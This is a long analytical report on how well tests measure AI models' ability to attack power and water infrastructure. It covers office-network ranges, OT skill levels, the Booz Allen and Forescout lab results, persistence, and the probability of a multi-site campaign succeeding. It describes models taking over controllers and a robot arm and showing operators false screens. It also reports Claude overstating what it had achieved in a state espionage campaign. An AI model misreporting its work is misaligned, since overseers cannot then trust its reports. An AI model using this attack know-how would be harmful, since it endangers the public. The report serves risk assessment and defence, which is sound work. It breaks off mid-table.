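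But choosing tests from observed attacks favours common intrusions over rare, very large ones. Suppose 10,000 ordinary intrusions a year cost $1 million each, and one attack every ten years costs $100 billion. Each kind then causes $10 billion a year in expected damage. But ordinary intrusions outnumber the huge attacks by 100,000 to one, so a random sample of 12,000 attacks would have about an 89 per cent chance of containing no huge attack. A tester working from such a sample would design no tests for the attacks that cause half of the expected damage.

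Considering severity helps a little. For instance, the DeepMind malware pattern includes WannaCry and NotPetya. But only recorded attacks can be given extra weight for their severity, and no cyberattack has ever blacked out 100 million people for a week.

The 12,000 cases are also biased toward what people tried to do with the AI of the time, typically researching known flaws or making fraudulent emails more persuasive. If a new model made it possible to run 50 intrusions at once, records of past misuse would not show it until someone had tried.

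The Frontier Model Forum recommends starting from the worst outcome, which avoids this problem in principle, but a benchmark that fits is hard to find. When it suggests that developers link their threat models to test scores, its example is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix problems in ordinary software projects.

Public tests of hacking are closer to the subject, but most are no larger in scale. Liu and colleagues compared seven of these tests, including their own. One consists of capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, two cover individual vulnerabilities, two involve penetration testing, and two cover a fuller attack on a company network. None involves an attacker pursuing a single goal across several organisations.

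### From one company to a region

Suppose an attacker used GPT-6.2 Astra, without safeguards, against 50 electricity companies, and each office network fell as Zero Energy did. The model would cost $168 per network, or $8,400 in total. Even if each real network cost a hundred times as much, the total would be under $1 million. At the staffing level of the 2015 attack in Ukraine, 50 sites would have needed more than 300 people, though those people also had to operate the controls. The expense of skilled labour has helped protect utilities from intrusion on this scale, but it may not protect their office networks much longer.

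The calculation assumes that success at one network carries over to 50 others. Twelve runs on Zero Energy show that the model can repeat an attack on the same network, but Zero Energy has no cloud services, old equipment or thousands of employees, so the runs don't show how the model would do against companies that have them. AgentCyberRange has more variety, but its published results are for older models with tight limits. Running a current model through its eight networks for several days each would be cheap and very informative.

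AISI's test also doesn't show how much these models would add to a human team. According to the Frontier Model Forum, almost all current thresholds focus on how much a model helps people, but AISI measured only what the models did alone. An unskilled attacker using a model may achieve about as much as the model does alone, since the models needed nothing beyond the objective. A state's hacking unit, though, could probably take over a network like Zero Energy already, so the test doesn't show whether the model would save it a few days or let it attempt something it couldn't do before.

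AISI ended the test once the model had the credential. Even an attacker with complete control of a utility's office network would be only about as far along as the group behind the Ukrainian blackout was months before it happened.

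## Testing knowledge of operational technology

An attacker who controls a utility's office network still has to reach the control network, make the equipment there do something harmful, and keep it doing so long enough to matter. This takes knowledge of operational technology. Testers have tried to measure that knowledge in very different ways. One contest gave an AI agent files to analyse, and a consultancy let AI models move a robot arm.

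The scarcity of this knowledge has helped protect plants. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the expertise and effort OT requires have often discouraged hackers, and that security specialists think AI is lowering this barrier. If they are right, the attackers who gain most will be those who can already break into office networks but don't know how to manipulate industrial control systems.

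### Why access to a control network isn't enough

Industrial plants run largely on *programmable logic controllers* (PLCs), rugged computers that read sensors and operate pumps, valves and motors. A PLC at a waterworks might start a pump when a tank runs low and stop it when the tank is full. Staff monitor and control the plant through software called SCADA.

These devices exchange messages in industrial protocols such as Modbus and DNP3. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) lists these protocols, proprietary hardware and unusual operating constraints among the differences between OT and IT. Anyone can learn a protocol from public documents, but the effect of a valid command depends on how engineers built each plant.

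If an attacker stops the pump that fills a town's water tank, the taps keep running until the tank is empty. A tank holding 1,000 cubic metres lasts ten hours if the town uses 100 an hour. An operator who notices in that time can restart the pump before anyone loses water. To cause a lasting shortage, the attacker would have to keep the operator from restarting the pump or damage the equipment, and either would take much more knowledge of the plant.

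Safety equipment also makes it harder for an attacker to damage machines. A *protective relay* trips a circuit breaker when it detects an electrical fault, and many machines have local settings that override remote commands. These protections may interrupt service, as in a cascading blackout, but they usually prevent damage to the machine.

Operators can often run a plant by hand, as the Ukrainian utilities did after the 2015 attack, but perhaps not for long. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) cites a SANS survey in which only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours, though some of the others could presumably continue in part. GovAI's $100 billion blackout lasts about a week, so manual operation might cover only the first two days.

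Plants also differ in how easily an attack can spread through their networks. SANS reviewed OT incidents and found that attackers moved quickly from entry to impact where networks had few internal barriers, while the same intrusions were slower and "louder" at well-structured sites. An attack that works at one plant may therefore fail at another, even if both treat water.

Cyberattacks can still have physical effects. *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* (TechTarget) reports that the security company Waterfall counted 57 cyberattacks with physical impact worldwide in 2025. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven American states over six months of 2026, causing flooding and loss of pressure. Attackers can also do damage by accident, though causing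 a chosen effect and making it last is much harder. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) notes that industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attack could stop a plant.

### Four levels of OT skill

A test of skill with operational technology may measure recall, planning, access or a controlled effect. These levels are easy to confuse in headlines, because a model described as "hacking a power plant" might have done any of the four.

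| Level | What the model has to do | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Answer questions about equipment and protocols, or interpret files from a plant | Whether the model could choose a course of action |
| Planning | Work out the steps from a described target to a goal | Whether the steps would work |
| Access | Reach the control network and communicate with devices on it | Whether the model could do anything useful there |
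| Controlled effect | Make the process behave as the attacker intended | How long the effect would last, and whether it would work at another plant |

Success at one level of the table doesn't guarantee success at the levels above it. A model could get into a controller with a factory-set password without understanding anything about the process, or describe the process perfectly but fail to get in.

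### Recall and analysis in the Dragos contest

Dragos runs a yearly capture-the-flag (CTF) contest on industrial systems. More than 1,000 teams entered the 48-hour event in October 2025. One entrant was CAI, an AI agent made by the Spanish company Alias Robotics. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who work at the company, wrote up CAI's performance.

The 34 challenges involved analyzing phishing, computer logs, recorded industrial traffic, unfamiliar programs and other forensic evidence. CAI solved 32. It led the contest between the seventh and eighth hours and finished sixth, even though its makers stopped it after 24 hours. The top three human teams each solved 33 challenges, including a 1,000-point program analysis challenge that no other team solved.

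The company emphasises CAI's speed. The agent scored its first 10,000 points 37 per cent faster than the average of the top five human teams, but only about 3 per cent faster than the quickest, which reached that score ten minutes later. CAI also took every hint, and the published table of scores omits the deductions for hints, so the comparison may overstate its performance. People fetched the challenges, submitted the answers and gave the agent some guidance.

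The contest belongs mainly at the recall level, although contestants also had to work out what someone had done from the traces left behind, which is a defender's job. An attacker inside a plant needs some of the same skills, such as reading industrial traffic to see which device does what. But contestants did not have to decide what to do to a live process or deal with an operator trying to undo it.

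On CAIBench, a large collection of general security tests, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report success rates of about 70 per cent on knowledge tasks but only 20 to 40 per cent on multi-step scenarios against an adversary. These 2025 figures have surely risen since, but the gap is still a reason not to treat a high score on OT questions as evidence that a model can attack a plant.

### Planning without execution

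The security company Frenos tested the planning level in October 2026. It gave ten unnamed models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps needed to reach specific objectives. In 2,520 of the nearly 17,000 tests, the models tried to construct a complete attack plan. Frenos scored the plans, and no model carried one out.

Three models produced successful plans in roughly 90 per cent of attempts. Others did far worse, according to Sabin:

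| Models | Successful plans |
|---|---|
| Top three | About 90% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Three models that Frenos placed at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest American open-weight model | 5.2% |

If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model made 252. Sampling error would then be at most about six percentage points, far too small to explain these gaps, unless the attempts repeated a few scenarios.

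Strangely, three frontier models did worse than a model anyone can download. Safeguards may be the reason, because a model that refuses to plan an attack gets the same score as one that can't. An assessor would need to know which had happened, because an attacker who gets around the safeguards may overcome a refusal but not a lack of knowledge. Nobody outside Frenos can investigate this without the models' names.

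Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, said the software guiding the models was fairly simple and that better tools could have improved their results. But the models were given information that a real attacker would have to collect, and they didn't have to carry out their plans on controllers that might reject a command. A model that scores 90 per cent on planning could therefore succeed much less often in a real plant.

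A real intrusion reached about the same level. In May 2026 Dragos described an attacker who used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to map the networks of several Mexican government organisations. The AI identified a management interface in the water sector as a possible route towards OT. Pogorelec reports no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems. The AI reduced the time and expertise the attacker needed to find a promising target and plan an approach.

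### Cooling Tower

AISI's Cooling Tower range requires the model to carry out its plan. It simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Some of the steps are ordinary IT work. As in The Last Ones, there are no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

Models made little progress at first. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that by February 2026 the newest ones averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and that no run got past three. This was still an improvement on earlier models, which couldn't reliably complete any steps.

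In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to finish Cooling Tower with a budget of 100 million tokens. The model got stuck on the IT sections, so AISI warned against concluding that it was weak at OT. The Decoder reported in *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed on the IT steps.

A little arithmetic shows why such a failure says almost nothing about OT. The chance of finishing the range is the chance of getting through the IT sections multiplied by the chance of completing the rest from there:

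P(finish) = P(IT) × P(OT, given IT)

If P(IT), the probability that the model gets past the office network, is close to zero, P(finish) will be too, however much the model knows about controllers. A model with expert knowledge of controllers would then score about the same as one with none.

Cooling Tower's IT sections may also be less relevant to some real plants. CISA has warned that attackers use AI-generated scripts against industrial controllers, exploiting familiar weaknesses such as direct connections to the internet. A model that couldn't get through the IT sections might still be useful against a small utility whose controllers are exposed in this way.

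AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs in May. The chance of finishing is the chance of completing the IT part multiplied by the chance of then completing the OT part. If the chance of finishing is 0.3, the chance of completing the OT part after the IT part must be at least 0.3, because the chance of completing the IT part cannot exceed 1. If the model completed the IT part in half its runs, the OT figure would be 0.6. With only ten runs, however, the true completion rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent.

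Within a few weeks, AISI went from having almost no evidence about Mythos Preview's OT skill to having fairly good evidence that it could attack one simulated control system. The model may hardly have improved at OT in that time. Better IT skills alone could have produced the change by letting AISI see OT abilities that the model already had.

### Real equipment in Booz Allen's laboratory

The most dramatic results come from Booz Allen, which tested frontier models on an isolated mock factory at its laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia. The testbed had hundreds of IT and OT devices, arranged in layered zones like those of a working plant. It included real controllers, a SCADA system, a motor drive, sensors and a robot arm. The testers told the models which ranges of network addresses to work in but gave them no engineering documents or advice about OT.

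The models met all eight objectives that Booz Allen set. In the last test, a model found the robot arm, took administrative control and moved it, which was a modest but controlled effect on a physical machine. In another test, a model took over the screens in the control room. It recognised that it could send real commands to the controllers while the screens showed operators false information.

In one run, a model got from the perimeter to the control network in just over 16 minutes. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes the starting point as a "perimeter compromise", so the time may not include getting through the outer defences. Even so, 16 minutes gives human defenders very little time to react. The attackers who targeted three Ukrainian companies took months, but they had to learn about all three.

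Other findings tell an assessor more about OT skill than the speed does:

- One model noticed that a protective relay was repeatedly asking for a reply that never came. It recognised the relay as critical to safety and worked out how it might deceive the device. This was impressive planning, but Pogorelec describes the method only as something that could work under the right conditions.
- A model discovered that a single gateway already had working connections to fourteen OT devices, including every PLC it had identified. Control of that gateway would reach all of them at once. At a plant built this way, operating many devices might take little more skill than operating one.
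- The equipment sometimes resisted. One controller at first refused an order to stop, and on one run a local setting blocked a remote motor start. The models often found another way.

The models mostly relied on the devices' own protocols and default passwords. A skilled engineer could have done the same, but Pogorelec writes that the work used to take several specialists and days of effort. A test of zero-day discovery would have measured almost none of this ability.

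The result has clear limits. "Eight of eight" is the number of objectives met, not the success rate, so a model that failed four times and then succeeded would still have met its objective. The models also had to wait for a person's approval before causing any physical effect, a sensible precaution, but one that could also stop a mistake that would have made the attack fail. Moving an arm is also much easier than halting production for a week while staff try to restart it.

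### A controller destroyed by accident

The security company Forescout also used real equipment, but its results were much less favorable to AI. Its researchers had Claude help them adapt an existing exploit for one model of WAGO controller to work on another. Jones (2026) reports in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* that water utilities, among others, use such devices.

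They succeeded, but only after steering Claude out of dead ends, correcting false leads and supplying technical context. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes and cost $535.74 in tokens, for one exploit on one device. Repeating that stage for 50 different controllers would cost about $27,000 and take 427 hours, with an expert on hand for much of it, so expertise would limit an attacker working this way far more than money would.

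When the researchers tried to extend the exploit to keep control of the device, they permanently disabled it. OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026) treats the incident as a sign that AI could make attacks on infrastructure easier, but notes that criminals had not yet used the exploit.

The accident shows why a test should record unintended damage separately. The attempt failed to produce a controlled effect, but someone would have to replace the controller. That outcome might satisfy an attacker who only wanted to stop the plant, though it would not satisfy a spy who needed to stay hidden.

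The contrast with Booz Allen is smaller than it looks because Forescout's task involved low-level code on a small device that tolerates few errors, whereas Booz Allen's models could mostly use functions the manufacturers had provided. An assessor who cares about attacks like the Ukrainian one should give more weight to Booz Allen's kind of task. Forescout's is more relevant to attackers who want to plant their own code in a controller.

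### The water-plant emulation

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, used Claude to help defenders repeat attacks safely. Defenders often receive only a written description of an attack, and they need to repeat it to check that their new protections work. This can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) explains that the laboratory's agent, ALOHA, turns the description into working steps and runs them against an isolated copy of the system.

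In summer 2025, researchers tested ALOHA on a model of a water treatment plant that combines computers with a physical process. ALOHA reconstructed an attack of more than 100 steps in three hours instead of several weeks. If "several weeks" means at least two 40-hour working weeks, ALOHA was at least about 27 times faster.

According to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, the researchers had built some of the tools in advance. When one of them failed, Claude detected the failure and switched to another known method. The model was Claude Sonnet 4, which is now well behind the best models, so the result underestimates what AI can do in this role today.

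But someone else had already done the hardest part of the attack, choosing the target and working out the steps, and the agent only had to make those steps run. The test therefore measures how quickly a model can repeat a known attack, which matters if attackers want to copy one plant's attack at another. It provides little evidence that the model could design an attack. Both accounts report the time saved, but not what happened to the simulated water supply. PNNL recommends testing ALOHA next on different types of systems.

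### Comparing the evidence

The table puts the studies side by side.

| Study | Level | Setting | What the result counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragos contest | Recall | Files and recorded traffic | Challenges solved |
| Frenos | Planning | Information about targets | Successful plans |
| Cooling Tower | Access, then an attack on the controls | One simulated system | Steps and completed runs |
| Forescout | Access to a device | One real controller | A working exploit |
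| Water plant | Execution of a known attack | Model of one plant | Time to rebuild the attack |
| Booz Allen | Access and controlled effect | One testbed with real equipment | Objectives met |

None of these results measures how long customers would have lost service, which separates a nuisance from infrastructure-scale harm. A test that awards one point for opening a breaker would give the same score to a 15-minute outage and a three-day one, even though the second would leave the same customers without service for 288 times as long.

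Derek Fisher, founder of the training company Securely Built, told SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* that attackers on OT networks may wait until an attack would have the greatest impact, such as winter for the energy sector. Tests on a laboratory plant don't reproduce these seasonal conditions unless the testers simulate them.

Real equipment makes a test more convincing in some ways, because a simulated controller does only what its programmer thought of. A simulation might not have included the local setting that blocked Booz Allen's motor. But testers can't flood a town or burn out a large transformer to see how long repairs take. Simulation is the only practical way to measure serious consequences, provided engineers have checked it against real plants. Testers can also combine the two. Booz Allen's *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* describes a platform that connects real devices to simulated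 ones.

 

As with AISI's office networks, a result from one plant may not carry over to others. A model that could successfully attack half of all plants would have an even chance of succeeding against the one a laboratory happened to build. Success there would show that an attack was possible, but not how many other plants were at risk.

Most of the testers also have a commercial interest in their results. Booz Allen sells OT defence, and it released an earlier report on AI attackers alongside Guile, a product that lures them away from real systems. According to ExecutiveBiz, the company also called for enforceable deadlines for infrastructure operators to show they are ready for such attacks, which would presumably bring it customers. Frenos sells simulated attacks on OT, according to CIO Influence's *Frenos Launches Industry’s First IT/OT Cybersecurity Intelligence Catalog*. Alias Robotics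 made the agent whose speed it praised, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that Claude helps defenders.

This gives the companies a reason to choose striking tests and publish the ones that worked, though it doesn't make their results false. Booz Allen designed both the plant and the objectives, so its decisions about passwords and connections helped determine the outcome. Forescout's finding that AI needed a lot of help is easier to trust, because a security company gains little by playing down a threat. AISI has no product to sell, but its OT evidence comes from a single undefended range.

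### A test that isolates OT skill

Testers could avoid the problem with Cooling Tower by giving the model access to the control network at the start. The model would begin at an engineer's workstation with a valid login, so weak IT skills could no longer prevent the test from measuring its knowledge of the plant. The task would specify an outcome, such as reducing the water supply to a simulated town, and let the model choose the method.

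The plant should behave like a real one, with its safety equipment on and trained operators who watch the process, respond to problems and take manual control when they choose. The main score would be the customer-hours of service lost before the operators restored it. Testers would separately record accidental damage and any step where the model refused to continue.

Testing a model at several plants would be much better than testing it at one. If its true success rate were spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent across plants, a hundred runs at one plant would estimate its average across all plants with a typical error of 29 percentage points. Ten runs at each of ten plants would cut the error to 10 points with the same total number of runs. The plants should use equipment from different makers, and the model should not have seen their designs.

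To measure uplift, testers would also need human participants. The most informative group would be experienced intruders with no OT background, half working with the model and half without it. Control engineers working without the model would provide a standard for comparison. If the intruders with the model did nearly as well as the engineers, the scarcity of OT expertise would no longer offer much protection. Testers should provide the plant's documents in some runs but not others, because an attacker who has spent time on the office network may have stolen them.

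An assessor could then combine the result with a separate test of access. If a model reached the control network at 80 per cent of plants and caused a serious outage at 30 per cent of those, its overall rate would be 24 per cent. But it would be wrong to multiply averages from unrelated sets of plants, because a company with a well-protected office network may also have better safety equipment and more practised operators. The plants a model can enter may therefore be the ones where it can do the most harm.

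## Testing persistence and coordination across many targets

To cut power to a whole region, attackers who can shut down one plant must also keep their access at the first site until they are ready at the last, then act at all the sites together. GovAI found that this coordination limits most attackers on a power grid, but most public tests of AI models cover one network and end within two days.

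### Staying in while someone is looking

*Persistence* means keeping useful access to a network for weeks or months while defenders look for it. Access to a forgotten test server doesn't count if the attacker can't reach anything useful from it. The attackers in the Ukrainian case kept their access for six months, but apparently nobody was watching the control networks, so this is better evidence of their patience than of their skill at hiding.

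Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, sets a harder standard for persistence. American agencies said in February 2024 that it had entered the networks of energy, water, transport and communications organisations and had kept access to some victims' IT systems for at least five years. SimSpace's *Critical infrastructure AI cyber attacks* describes the group as positioning itself for possible future disruption. Nobody has publicly tied an outage to the group, so its record shows how long a capable state can stay inside a network, but not whether it could have cut off power.

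*Modelling large-scale cyber attacks from advanced AI systems with Advanced Persistent Threats* (2023) estimates that a state-linked group needs at least 10,000 hours of skilled labour to attack a high-value target, such as a government department or critical infrastructure. Its main example is SolarWinds, a Russian espionage operation that reached its victims through an infected software update. Customers installed the update in spring 2020, and nobody discovered the malware until December.

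Technology executives told the US Senate that at least 1,000 engineers had worked on the SolarWinds attack. Their companies were among the victims, which gave them a reason to exaggerate, so the study assumes 200 people working 40-hour weeks for eight weeks, or 64,000 hours. It separately guesses that assembling about 1,000 servers around the world would take at least 10,000 hours. Both estimates are little better than intuition, so the 10,000-hour figure is useful only as an order of magnitude.

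### Long tasks and long stays

Testers can't yet measure anything close to 10,000 hours of work. They measure a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a stated reliability, where length means the time a human expert would need. AISI uses 80 per cent reliability, and put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task.

These horizons are growing quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that they were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and the figure stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a similar pace from the firm Lyptus Research, which worked with ten security professionals.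 Lyptus found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 and a horizon of about three hours, at 50 per cent reliability, for two models that are now well behind the best. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so its tests can't measure how far the newest models' horizons extend beyond that.

The people behind SolarWinds presumably split the 10,000 hours of work into much smaller pieces and did them in parallel, and copies of a model can do the same. A hundred copies working at human speed would finish in a little over four days if the work divided perfectly. If labour were the only constraint, AI could reach the standard years earlier than it would by extending the trend to a single 10,000-hour task. Going from 12 hours to 10,000 takes 9.7 doublings, which would need just under four years at 4.7 months each, or six and a half years at eight months.

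A model's time horizon doesn't measure how long it can keep access to a network without being caught. An attacker waiting for a crisis may do almost no work for weeks, but has to stay undetected the whole time. A model with a time horizon of 1,000 hours could be caught on its second day, while one that struggles with any task over an hour could keep a foothold for a year.

Short tests also give very weak evidence about whether a model can keep its access for months. Suppose a model has the same small chance of losing access every day. For it to have roughly an even chance of lasting 180 days, that daily chance must be below 0.4 per cent (0.996¹⁸⁰ ≈ 0.49). Establishing this with 95 per cent confidence from one-day tests would take about 780 of them without a single loss. Twelve perfect runs could not rule out a daily loss rate of 20 per cent at the same confidence level. The assumption of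 constant risk is also doubtful, because over six months a real company changes passwords, replaces computers and reviews old alerts.

### What defenders change

The best public evidence on defended networks comes from *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, April 2026). In the study, Claude Opus 4.6 attacked cyber ranges with and without AI defenders that could block traffic, change passwords and isolate machines. It took between 41 and 100 per cent of the targets in undefended ranges, and a reported 0 to 55 per cent in defended ones.

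These figures are shares of the flags or machines in a network, not success rates across attempts, so they don't measure an attacker's chance of winning. The table shows four of the comparisons, with Opus 4.6 on both sides.

| Network | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| Six machines, one hour | 6 of 6 flags | 0 to 4, depending on where the defenders were |
| 30 machines, one hour | 20 of 30 flags | 0 to 21, depending on where the defenders were |
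| Technology company | 11 of 13 machines in about 4 hours | 6 of 13 in about 12 hours |
| Healthcare provider and government agency | All 15 machines in about 48 hours | None in about 7 hours |

The reported ceiling of 55 per cent does not cover the weaker defences. When a defender protected only one machine, the attacker still captured 60 to 70 per cent of the flags. When a smaller model defended the technology company, the attacker took 11 machines, as many as with no defender. The 55 per cent figure seems to come from dividing the six machines taken against Opus 4.6 by the 11 taken with no defender.

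On the 30-machine network, the successful defenders blocked so much traffic that nothing could reach any of the servers. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues score this as complete prevention, but a company would consider it an outage. Colonial Pipeline's staff similarly stopped their own fuel deliveries. A test for infrastructure has to count the service that defenders switch off themselves, because an attacker may want that disruption.

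The zero in the last row comes from an uneven comparison. The undefended attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take both organisations, and its first session, of about four hours, yielded only three machines. The testers ended the defended run after about seven hours, when the attacker was making no progress. A fairer comparison is zero machines against about three. The smaller defender also held the attacker to zero machines, even though it put many of its protections in the wrong places. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues mostly credit strong passwords and other defences that were already in place.

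The technology company is the most interesting case for persistence. The defender noticed the attacker after about two hours, blocked its address and changed the staff passwords. The attacker kept working for another ten hours and still took control of the domain, because the new passwords could be recovered from a monitoring system that the defender had left badly protected. Getting noticed slowed the attacker to a third of its earlier speed. The case shows persistence over hours, but it is little evidence of whether an attacker could persist for months.

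It's hard to know whether real defenders would do better or worse. The defenders at the technology company and at the two linked organisations had administrators' passwords, a full map and a 30-minute head start. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks companies can't yet let AI defend them so freely. Detection can also fail completely, as it did when AISI had AI agents look for weaknesses in a copy of its own research platform and one basic commercial alerting system flagged none of their activity.

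In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) wrote that one fault of capture-the-flag tasks is that they represent defensive monitoring poorly, and described AISI's plans for ranges with defensive tools. Zero Energy now has such tools, but nobody responds to what they find.

### Copies, variety and timing

People use "coordination" for several abilities, and a model could have one without the others. An attacker may need to run many copies of a model at once, adapt to different targets, and make the effects happen at the same time.

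The main limit on running many copies of an agent is cost, which is small at $168 for a Zero Energy run, but more copies don't automatically get more done. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of agents that could communicate, on a 15-machine practice network with 27 flags. The single agent captured 14 flags. The team appeared to capture 19, but only 14 were legitimate because it had looked up published solutions. In their other experiments, one defender ran 66 agents in parallel and gave most of them the wrong tasks.

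Adapting to different targets is harder. The range with two organisations gives a rough idea of the difficulty. In its best single session on the undefended range, the attacker spent over 11 hours taking over the healthcare provider and never reached the government agency. It got through the rest partly because one administrator's password it cracked also opened six other machines. The second target fell sooner than it might have because it resembled the first, and that similarity makes adaptation harder to measure.

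Timing gets the least attention. AISI's ranges and *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* score a step the same whether it is completed in the first minute or the last. The success of an attack on a grid, however, depends on how many sites are down at the same time.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it assessed as Chinese and state-sponsored had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* calls the campaign the first publicly known state campaign with a frontier model as a core operator. People set the objectives and checked the results, while the model and the software around it did most of the reconnaissance, exploitation, movement through networks and data collection, largely with familiar open-source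 tools.

The campaign is good evidence that attackers can run many copies at once, because the system worked at a scale that no human team could match. It is weaker evidence of adaptation. If four of the 30 organisations were breached, the success rate was 13 per cent, and at that rate an attacker would have to try about 375 organisations to expect 50 successes. The campaign provides no evidence about timing, since espionage has no effects to synchronise. Irregular gives no figure for how long the group kept its access.

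Irregular also reports that Claude regularly overstated what it had achieved, sometimes claiming access that did not exist, so people had to check its work. This would matter much more in a timed attack than in espionage, where a spy who believes a false claim loses only a little time. If one claim in five is false, someone planning a blackout who believes they hold 60 sites actually holds 48, and may discover this only when they give the order. Newer models may well report more accurately, but tests should measure how accurate their reports are.

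### The attacks of autumn 2026

When Martin reported Chismon's views on 22 September 2026, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by AI agents (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using software written for authorised security testing, most prominently an open-source system called ARTEX, along with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models.

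The NCSC says these tools work faster and search more thoroughly than people without them, and cost little to run at scale. They exploit no new weaknesses, and ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything the agency has seen. They are also noisy, so they are easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that future tools may be quieter. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) adds that some attacks caused downtime and others left a foothold that agents or people could use later.

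The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public notice of 5 December, describes campaigns against organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that "super intelligence" here means "artificial intelligence", and that an executive order requires the FBI to use the term. The notice covers the stages from reconnaissance to data theft and does not mention synchronised disruption. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), people still pick the targets and supervise the attacks, and the FBI does not name victims or say how many incidents there were.

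The phrase "critical infrastructure sectors" also needs careful reading, because the FBI includes government and law enforcement among them. Stealing files from a police department would therefore count as an intrusion in one of these sectors. NCSC's *Cyber chief* predicts AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. If that prediction refers to intrusions at infrastructure organisations, the FBI's notice suggests that the United States already has them, but disrupting the services those organisations provide would be a very different event.

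In this wave, too, the evidence is strongest for running many copies. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control pages exposed on the internet, about 90 per cent of which first appeared after GitHub removed the software on 8 October. Some belong to researchers, but the removal clearly did not stop the spread. The attacks are weaker evidence of adaptation, because a tool that tries the same known weaknesses on thousands of organisations will find some that have them without adapting to any. That is enough for a criminal who will take any available victim, but much less useful to an attacker who needs particular power stations.

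Nothing so far shows that effects were timed to coincide. In mid-November, a Microsoft 365 outage, a nationwide halt to American flights and problems at large banks occurred within a few days of each other, and the FBI issued its first alert about ARTEX the same week. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that officials had not linked any of the outages to ARTEX. Several failures in one week are not evidence of coordination unless someone can show a common cause.

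| Case | Many copies | Different targets | Effects timed together | Long access under search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | No, people did the work | Three control systems | Yes, within 30 minutes | Over six months, but apparently unwatched |
| Volt Typhoon | Not shown | Several sectors | No | At least five years at some victims |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Yes | Partly, with few successes | No | Not shown |
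| Attacks of autumn 2026 | Yes | Weak evidence | No | Some footholds, of unknown length |

State hackers have therefore shown persistence and timing, and AI-run attacks have shown numbers. No public case combines them.

### Fifty sites at once

A simple calculation shows how strongly a campaign depends on the success rate at each site. Suppose an attack works only if at least 50 sites fall together, and the attackers try *n* sites with the same chance *p* of success at each. If the sites are independent, the chance that the whole attack works is

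P(at least 50) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 50 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* sites from *n*. With 100 sites and a 0.3 chance at each, the attack has about 2 chances in 100,000. Doubling the chance at each site to 0.6 raises this to about 98 per cent.

A moderate improvement in single intrusions can turn a campaign that is almost certain to fail into one that is likely to succeed. A rough estimate of the success rate per site is therefore nearly useless for judging a campaign. At a rate of 0.45 the campaign succeeds 18 per cent of the time, and at 0.55 it succeeds 87 per cent of the time. Testers would need nearly 400 runs on different networks to estimate the rate to within five percentage points.

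Attackers can get a similar benefit from having more targets. If they keep the 0.3 chance but can try 200 interchangeable sites, meaning they don't care which ones they compromise, they will succeed against at least 50 about 95 per cent of the time. Ransomware gangs often have interchangeable targets. The targets in a power grid are only partly interchangeable, because some power stations and substations matter far more than others.

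All of this assumes that outcomes at different sites are independent, but they no longer are once one site detects the attackers and warns the others. The FBI's notice lists internet addresses and other signs of the attackers' activity so that other organisations can search for them. Suppose each site has a 1 per cent chance of discovering the attackers during their preparations, and that one discovery at any site halves the attackers' chance of success at every site.

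| Sites tried | Chance at each site | Attack works, no warnings | Attack works, shared warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.002% | Under 0.001% |
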